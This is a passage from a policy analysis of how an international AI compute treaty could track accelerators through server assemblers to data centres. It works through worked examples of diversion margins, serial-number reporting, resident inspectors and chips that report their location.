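Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an Epoch AI estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced accelerators, or 78%, can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners, a mix of smaller and unknown companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

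"Traced" is used loosely here, because nobody followed individual chips. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership explains that the estimate starts mainly from chip designers' revenue, which is then divided among buyers using company statements and analysts' estimates. For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes raising the estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 from about 11% to about 13% because Meta's capital spending had grown. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing, without networking, was about $162 billion in the year to January 2026. Two percentage points of that is about $3.2 billion, or roughly 90,000 accelerators at $35,000 each. Such an adjustment is reasonable in a study of the market, but an inspector couldn't use the result to find 10,000 missing units.

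The estimate also includes accelerators that haven't reached their owners. Designers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes can be a server assembler, so an accelerator that the estimate assigns to Microsoft may still be on a test bench in Taiwan. Knowing the owner doesn't reveal the location either. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of data centres, which includes only large sites that public sources can confirm, covers facilities with about 3 million accelerators, or 15% of the 20.2 million.

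Assemblers' records would probably help most with the "other" owners. According to Epoch AI, the most important of these are neoclouds, followed by state-backed projects, companies that buy their own hardware, and research laboratories. Outsiders know least about these owners, but the OEMs that supply many of them have invoices that name them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose packaging plants finish 1 million accelerators a year, and each one takes three months to reach a data centre and start work. The number on the way at any moment is

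$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{3}{12} = 250{,}000$$

Inspectors count the accelerators that leave the packaging plants and those that data centres install. They don't count the 250,000 in between. They estimate that stock from the usual delivery time, and the estimate is good to within 5%. The largest loss that could hide in the margin of error is

$$250{,}000 \times 0.05 = 12{,}500$$

To the inspectors, this loss would look exactly as if the average delivery had become four and a half days slower.

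The 12,500 is a cumulative total, not a yearly allowance. Both ends keep running totals, so a smuggler who took the same number again next year would double the gap. But the margin would grow with production, and a smuggler could also exploit any genuine delay.

Both assumptions are somewhat optimistic. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components assumes eight weeks from packaging to sale, and installation takes further time. Futurum Group (2026), an analyst firm, surveyed 824 people who make decisions about data-centre chips, and 61.8% of those who buy computing hardware said that a new cluster took four months or more from purchase to first productive use. The two periods could overlap, since some of the second may be spent waiting for delivery, but six months from packaging to use would not be surprising. That would double the number of chips between packaging and use to 500,000, and the margin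 to 25,000. The 5% also looks optimistic, since two analysts' estimates of Nvidia's rack shipments in 2025 differed by 9%.

Real volumes are also larger than in the example. KGI forecasts 65,000 to 70,000 Nvidia racks in 2026, which implies 4.7 to 5.0 million accelerators. With the example's other assumptions unchanged, the margin would be about 60,000.

Even 12,500 uncounted H100s would be a serious loss under the treaty, which bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit, while a cluster of 12,500 would need about 22 hours. That cluster would use more than 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find most sites of that size if nobody is deliberately hiding them. But 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside, so someone could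 hide all 12,500 in 125 containers, though training one model across them would be harder.

#### What assemblers' reports would change

Suppose a smuggler diverts 2,500 accelerators a month as they leave the assemblers, the point at which diversion occurred in most of the known cases. Assume the three months are made up of one month on the way to the assembler, one month in its plant and one month between its dock and the data centre. About 83,000 accelerators are then in each stage.

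If a smuggler takes 2,500 accelerators a month and server assemblers file no reports, inspectors notice the first loss only after a month, when those accelerators fail to arrive at a data centre. After six months the smuggler has 15,000, but inspectors have found only 12,500 missing. They know that something is wrong, but the accelerators could have disappeared anywhere between the packaging plant and the data centre.

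**Monthly totals from assemblers.** Each assembler reports how many accelerators it received, shipped and had in stock. The inspectors have to estimate only the units in transit on the two stretches of transport, each to within 5% of 83,000, or about 4,200. After three months the gap between assemblers' shipments and data centres' installations is 5,000, which is outside the margin. By then the smuggler has 7,500, and the inspectors know that the loss happened after assembly. A smuggler who took units from both stretches could still hide about 8,300.

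**Serial numbers, but no reports from assemblers.** Packaging plants list the serial number of every accelerator, and data centres read the numbers when they install the chips. Even one missing unit leaves an open entry on the list, so there is no margin of error. But legitimate delivery times vary, so inspectors have to wait before they treat an open entry as suspicious. If they allow six months from packaging, they notice the first diverted units four months after the diversion began, by which time the smuggler has 10,000 accelerators.

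The list also includes accelerators that were not diverted. If 2% of accelerators miss the deadline because a building isn't ready or a customer keeps spares, about 1,700 legitimate units become overdue every month alongside the 2,500 diverted ones. The last known address for all of them is wherever the packaging plant sent them, so investigators would still need the assemblers' records to trace each unit, but would be asking for them months later.

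When assemblers also list the serial numbers they ship and who receives them, inspectors can set a deadline of two months after a shipment leaves the assembler. They notice the first missing units after two months, when the smuggler has 5,000, and they know which company should have the missing ones.

| What the agreement collects | Smallest loss that stands out | Diverted before anyone notices | Last known place |
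| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Totals from packaging plants and data centres | 12,500 | 15,000 | Packaging plant |
| The same, plus monthly totals from assemblers | about 4,200 on one stretch | 7,500 | Before, in or after assembly |
| Serial numbers from packaging plants and data centres | 1 | 10,000 | Packaging plant |
| Serial numbers from assemblers as well | 1 | 5,000 | Named recipient |

Leaving out assemblers therefore costs an agreement mostly sensitivity if it counts totals, and mostly time and location if it uses serial numbers.

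All four calculations assume that data centres report honestly. If the smuggler owned the declared data centre and reported the accelerators as installed, every list would match. Only an inspection would reveal this. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that a random sample of the expected chips is present. If 1% of a data centre's accelerators were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

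### Copied numbers and missing plants

In the example, the assemblers' reports are separate counts. But an assembler that is short of staff, or has something to hide, could report the number on its supplier's delivery note as the number received, then subtract its shipments to get a closing stock that nobody has counted. Its report would match the supplier's even if a pallet had gone missing on the way. If all assemblers did this, the margin would be back at 12,500 until somebody counted their stock.

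If two companies count independently and each has a 10% chance of missing a particular loss, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If one company copies the other's count, the chance that both miss it is 10%.

Honest counts by a supplier and an assembler rarely match exactly, because some deliveries are in transit and some labels are misread. An assembler whose receipts match its supplier's shipments to the unit every month is probably copying the supplier's figures. To make copying harder, an agreement could also collect the assembler's figures before releasing the supplier's, or ask for the serial numbers in the factory's test logs, which a delivery note doesn't contain.

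Plants that don't report at all are a bigger problem. If they handle 15% of the volume, 150,000 accelerators a year go through them unreported. That figure is plausible because it is the middle of KGI's range for the share of Nvidia's racks built outside the three big ODMs.

If the customers report what they install, the accelerators reappear in the records at the data centre, and about 37,500 are missing from them at any moment. If the customers are also outside the agreement, the 150,000 never reappear. After three years, inspectors would have no record of where 450,000 accelerators were, 36 times the margin in the original example. Smugglers would also choose the plants that don't report, so better reporting by the other 85% would do little to stop them.

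### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious response to assembly plants staying outside the agreement is for packaging plants and chip designers to send accelerators only to a list of assemblers that report. A company that stopped reporting would lose its place on the list. Nvidia's reported cuts to its list of approved Asian buyers suggest that a supplier can impose such conditions quickly. Scher and colleagues propose a stricter treaty, under which nobody could transfer accelerators without the coalition's authorisation, and the coalition would normally refuse sales to countries outside it.

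A milder version would work like a credit limit. An assembler would receive new accelerators only after accounting for most of the earlier ones, so a dishonest company could never lose more than its limit. An assembler that builds 20 racks a month would need a limit of 1,440 accelerators to cover a month's work. The approach makes much less sense for a large plant, because a tray line that handles 5,760 accelerators a day would need a limit of about 170,000 for a month, far more than any loss the agreement could tolerate. But small assemblers, which the limit suits better, are also the most likely to be outside the agreement.

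Supply conditions have three main drawbacks. Small assemblers would lose business if they couldn't afford the record-keeping, leaving buyers more dependent on a few ODMs. The threat of losing supply could encourage companies to hide problems, as it reportedly did with Flying Tiger, so an agreement would have to punish missing reports and unexplained losses, but not a company that promptly reports a discrepancy. Conditions on Nvidia's or TSMC's customers also don't affect accelerators that Chinese companies make and assemble at home, so China would have to impose the same rule on its own suppliers.

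Resident inspectors could check the reports on the spot, and there are precedents for this. Scher and colleagues mention that American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without inspectors present. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could watch the exits of certain missile factories around the clock for 13 years. Inspectors weighed large vehicles and sometimes X-rayed them, but didn't go inside the factories.

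The same arrangement might suit an assembler that wants to protect its designs. But weighing and X-raying won't reveal what an accelerator can do, so inspectors at the gate would need to read serial numbers from a sample of machines. They could then seal racks and containers so the data centre could confirm that nobody had opened them on the way. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras.

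Inspectors would cost little compared with the price of the accelerators passing through the plants. If 40 assembly plants each had one post for arrivals and one for departures, they would need 400 inspectors, since staffing a post day and night takes about five people. At $200,000 a year each, including travel and support, the inspectors would cost $80 million. That is $80 for each of the example's 1 million accelerators, or about 0.2% of a price of $35,000. Even at the small assembler with 20 racks a month, ten inspectors would cost only about $116 per accelerator.

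Recruiting the inspectors and getting them into the plants would be harder. Four hundred inspectors is more than 30 times the dozen or so export control officers that BIS had abroad in the early 2020s. Many of the plants are in Taiwan, which China would not accept as a separate member of a treaty. As a way around this, Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the United States, which lets the agency inspect Taiwanese nuclear facilities even though Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

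With fewer assembly sites, an agreement would need fewer inspectors. Ten plants would need 100 people instead of 400, and a smuggler would have fewer plants to choose from. The treaty would already let the coalition require governments to move accelerators into fewer monitored facilities, but doing the same with factories would conflict with what governments and companies are doing. The United States wants more assembly at home, cloud companies want several suppliers, and Nvidia has opened its rack designs so that more companies can build them. Concentrating production would also make an earthquake or a blockade more damaging, and it wouldn't help identify a false end user, as TSMC's supply of dies to Sophgo showed. It is therefore probably easier to bring the small plants into the agreement than to close them.

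#### Chips that report their location

An accelerator could also help confirm its location. In one design, servers at known places send a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a private key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 200 kilometres away. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't speed it up.

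Scher and Thiergart note that anyone who extracted a chip's key could make another chip pass for the original. A smuggler could then leave a cheap device with the key in Bangkok to answer the messages while the accelerator worked in China. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but they doubt that it would withstand a determined government.

Better protection will take time. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that new chips with secure location reporting would need at least two years of development, then more than a year of production before they made up most of the world's computing power. Sealing a separate secure processor in a tamper-proof case with an existing accelerator might take one to two years of development and another year for production and fitting. A year later, Scher and colleagues saw little progress and expected strong versions to take another two to five years. Nvidia's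 tracking software is available sooner, but it covers only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million accelerators. Governments can't rely on software updates either, because owners can refuse to install them.

Assemblers would still matter even with these chips. A boxed server can't answer messages, so there would still be little information about it during the three months between packaging and installation. Fitting a secure processor also requires physical access to the accelerator, and an assembly plant is the last place where nearly all new accelerators are easy to reach. Inspectors would first have to find the accelerators that are already in use.

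Server assemblers are also the first to switch on an accelerator inside a complete server. If the chip signed a record during the factory's tests, with the date and the time a nearby server took to reply, which would indicate the chip's location, an agreement would have evidence of the chip's arrival that didn't depend on delivery paperwork. Factories might not want to connect their test benches to outside servers. The chip could instead store a signed record and send it later, but that record would show only that the test took place, not where.

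### The case for skipping the assemblers

An agreement could still check only packaging plants and data centres. Scher and Thiergart's low-tech scheme comes close to this. They put the number of factories that fabricate the most advanced AI chips at fewer than 20, and would track new chips from there to the data centres. Countries would keep a registry of the chips and their owners. They mention that the chips undergo further work on the way, but don't propose separate controls for it.

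The argument for leaving assemblers out is strong if every accelerator has a serial number, because any missing unit would still be on the list, whatever happened to it in the meantime. The agreement would not have to cover dozens of factories that change every few months, and assemblers would not have to reveal their customers to a foreign inspector. The evidence on smuggling also supports leaving them out, since the known leaks of finished accelerators came after assembly, and an inspector at the declared data centre could have noticed many of them. If money for inspections is limited, more of it should go to data centres than to assembly plants.

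The case is weaker in an emergency. In the example, the six-month deadline gives a smuggler time to collect 10,000 accelerators. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find, because from a distance they look like any other computers. A government that wants to stop a forbidden training run needs an address within days. Asking assemblers for their records only after the deadline would waste the most useful months, and some of the records might be gone or altered by then.

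Checking every data centre is also harder than this argument implies, because there are tens of thousands of them worldwide. Most contain no accelerators, but a buyer can declare almost any of them as a destination. Inspectors learn which ones to visit from the assembler's shipping list.

It would be cheaper to have assembly plants file that list every month instead of hosting resident inspectors. The list would give the serial number of each accelerator shipped and the recipient's name and address. In the example, this alone would cut the smuggler's total from 10,000 to 5,000. An assembler could file a false list, but the named recipient would then have to explain within two months why the accelerators weren't there. Distributors would have to file the same list, because otherwise the last known address of many accelerators would be a distributor's warehouse.
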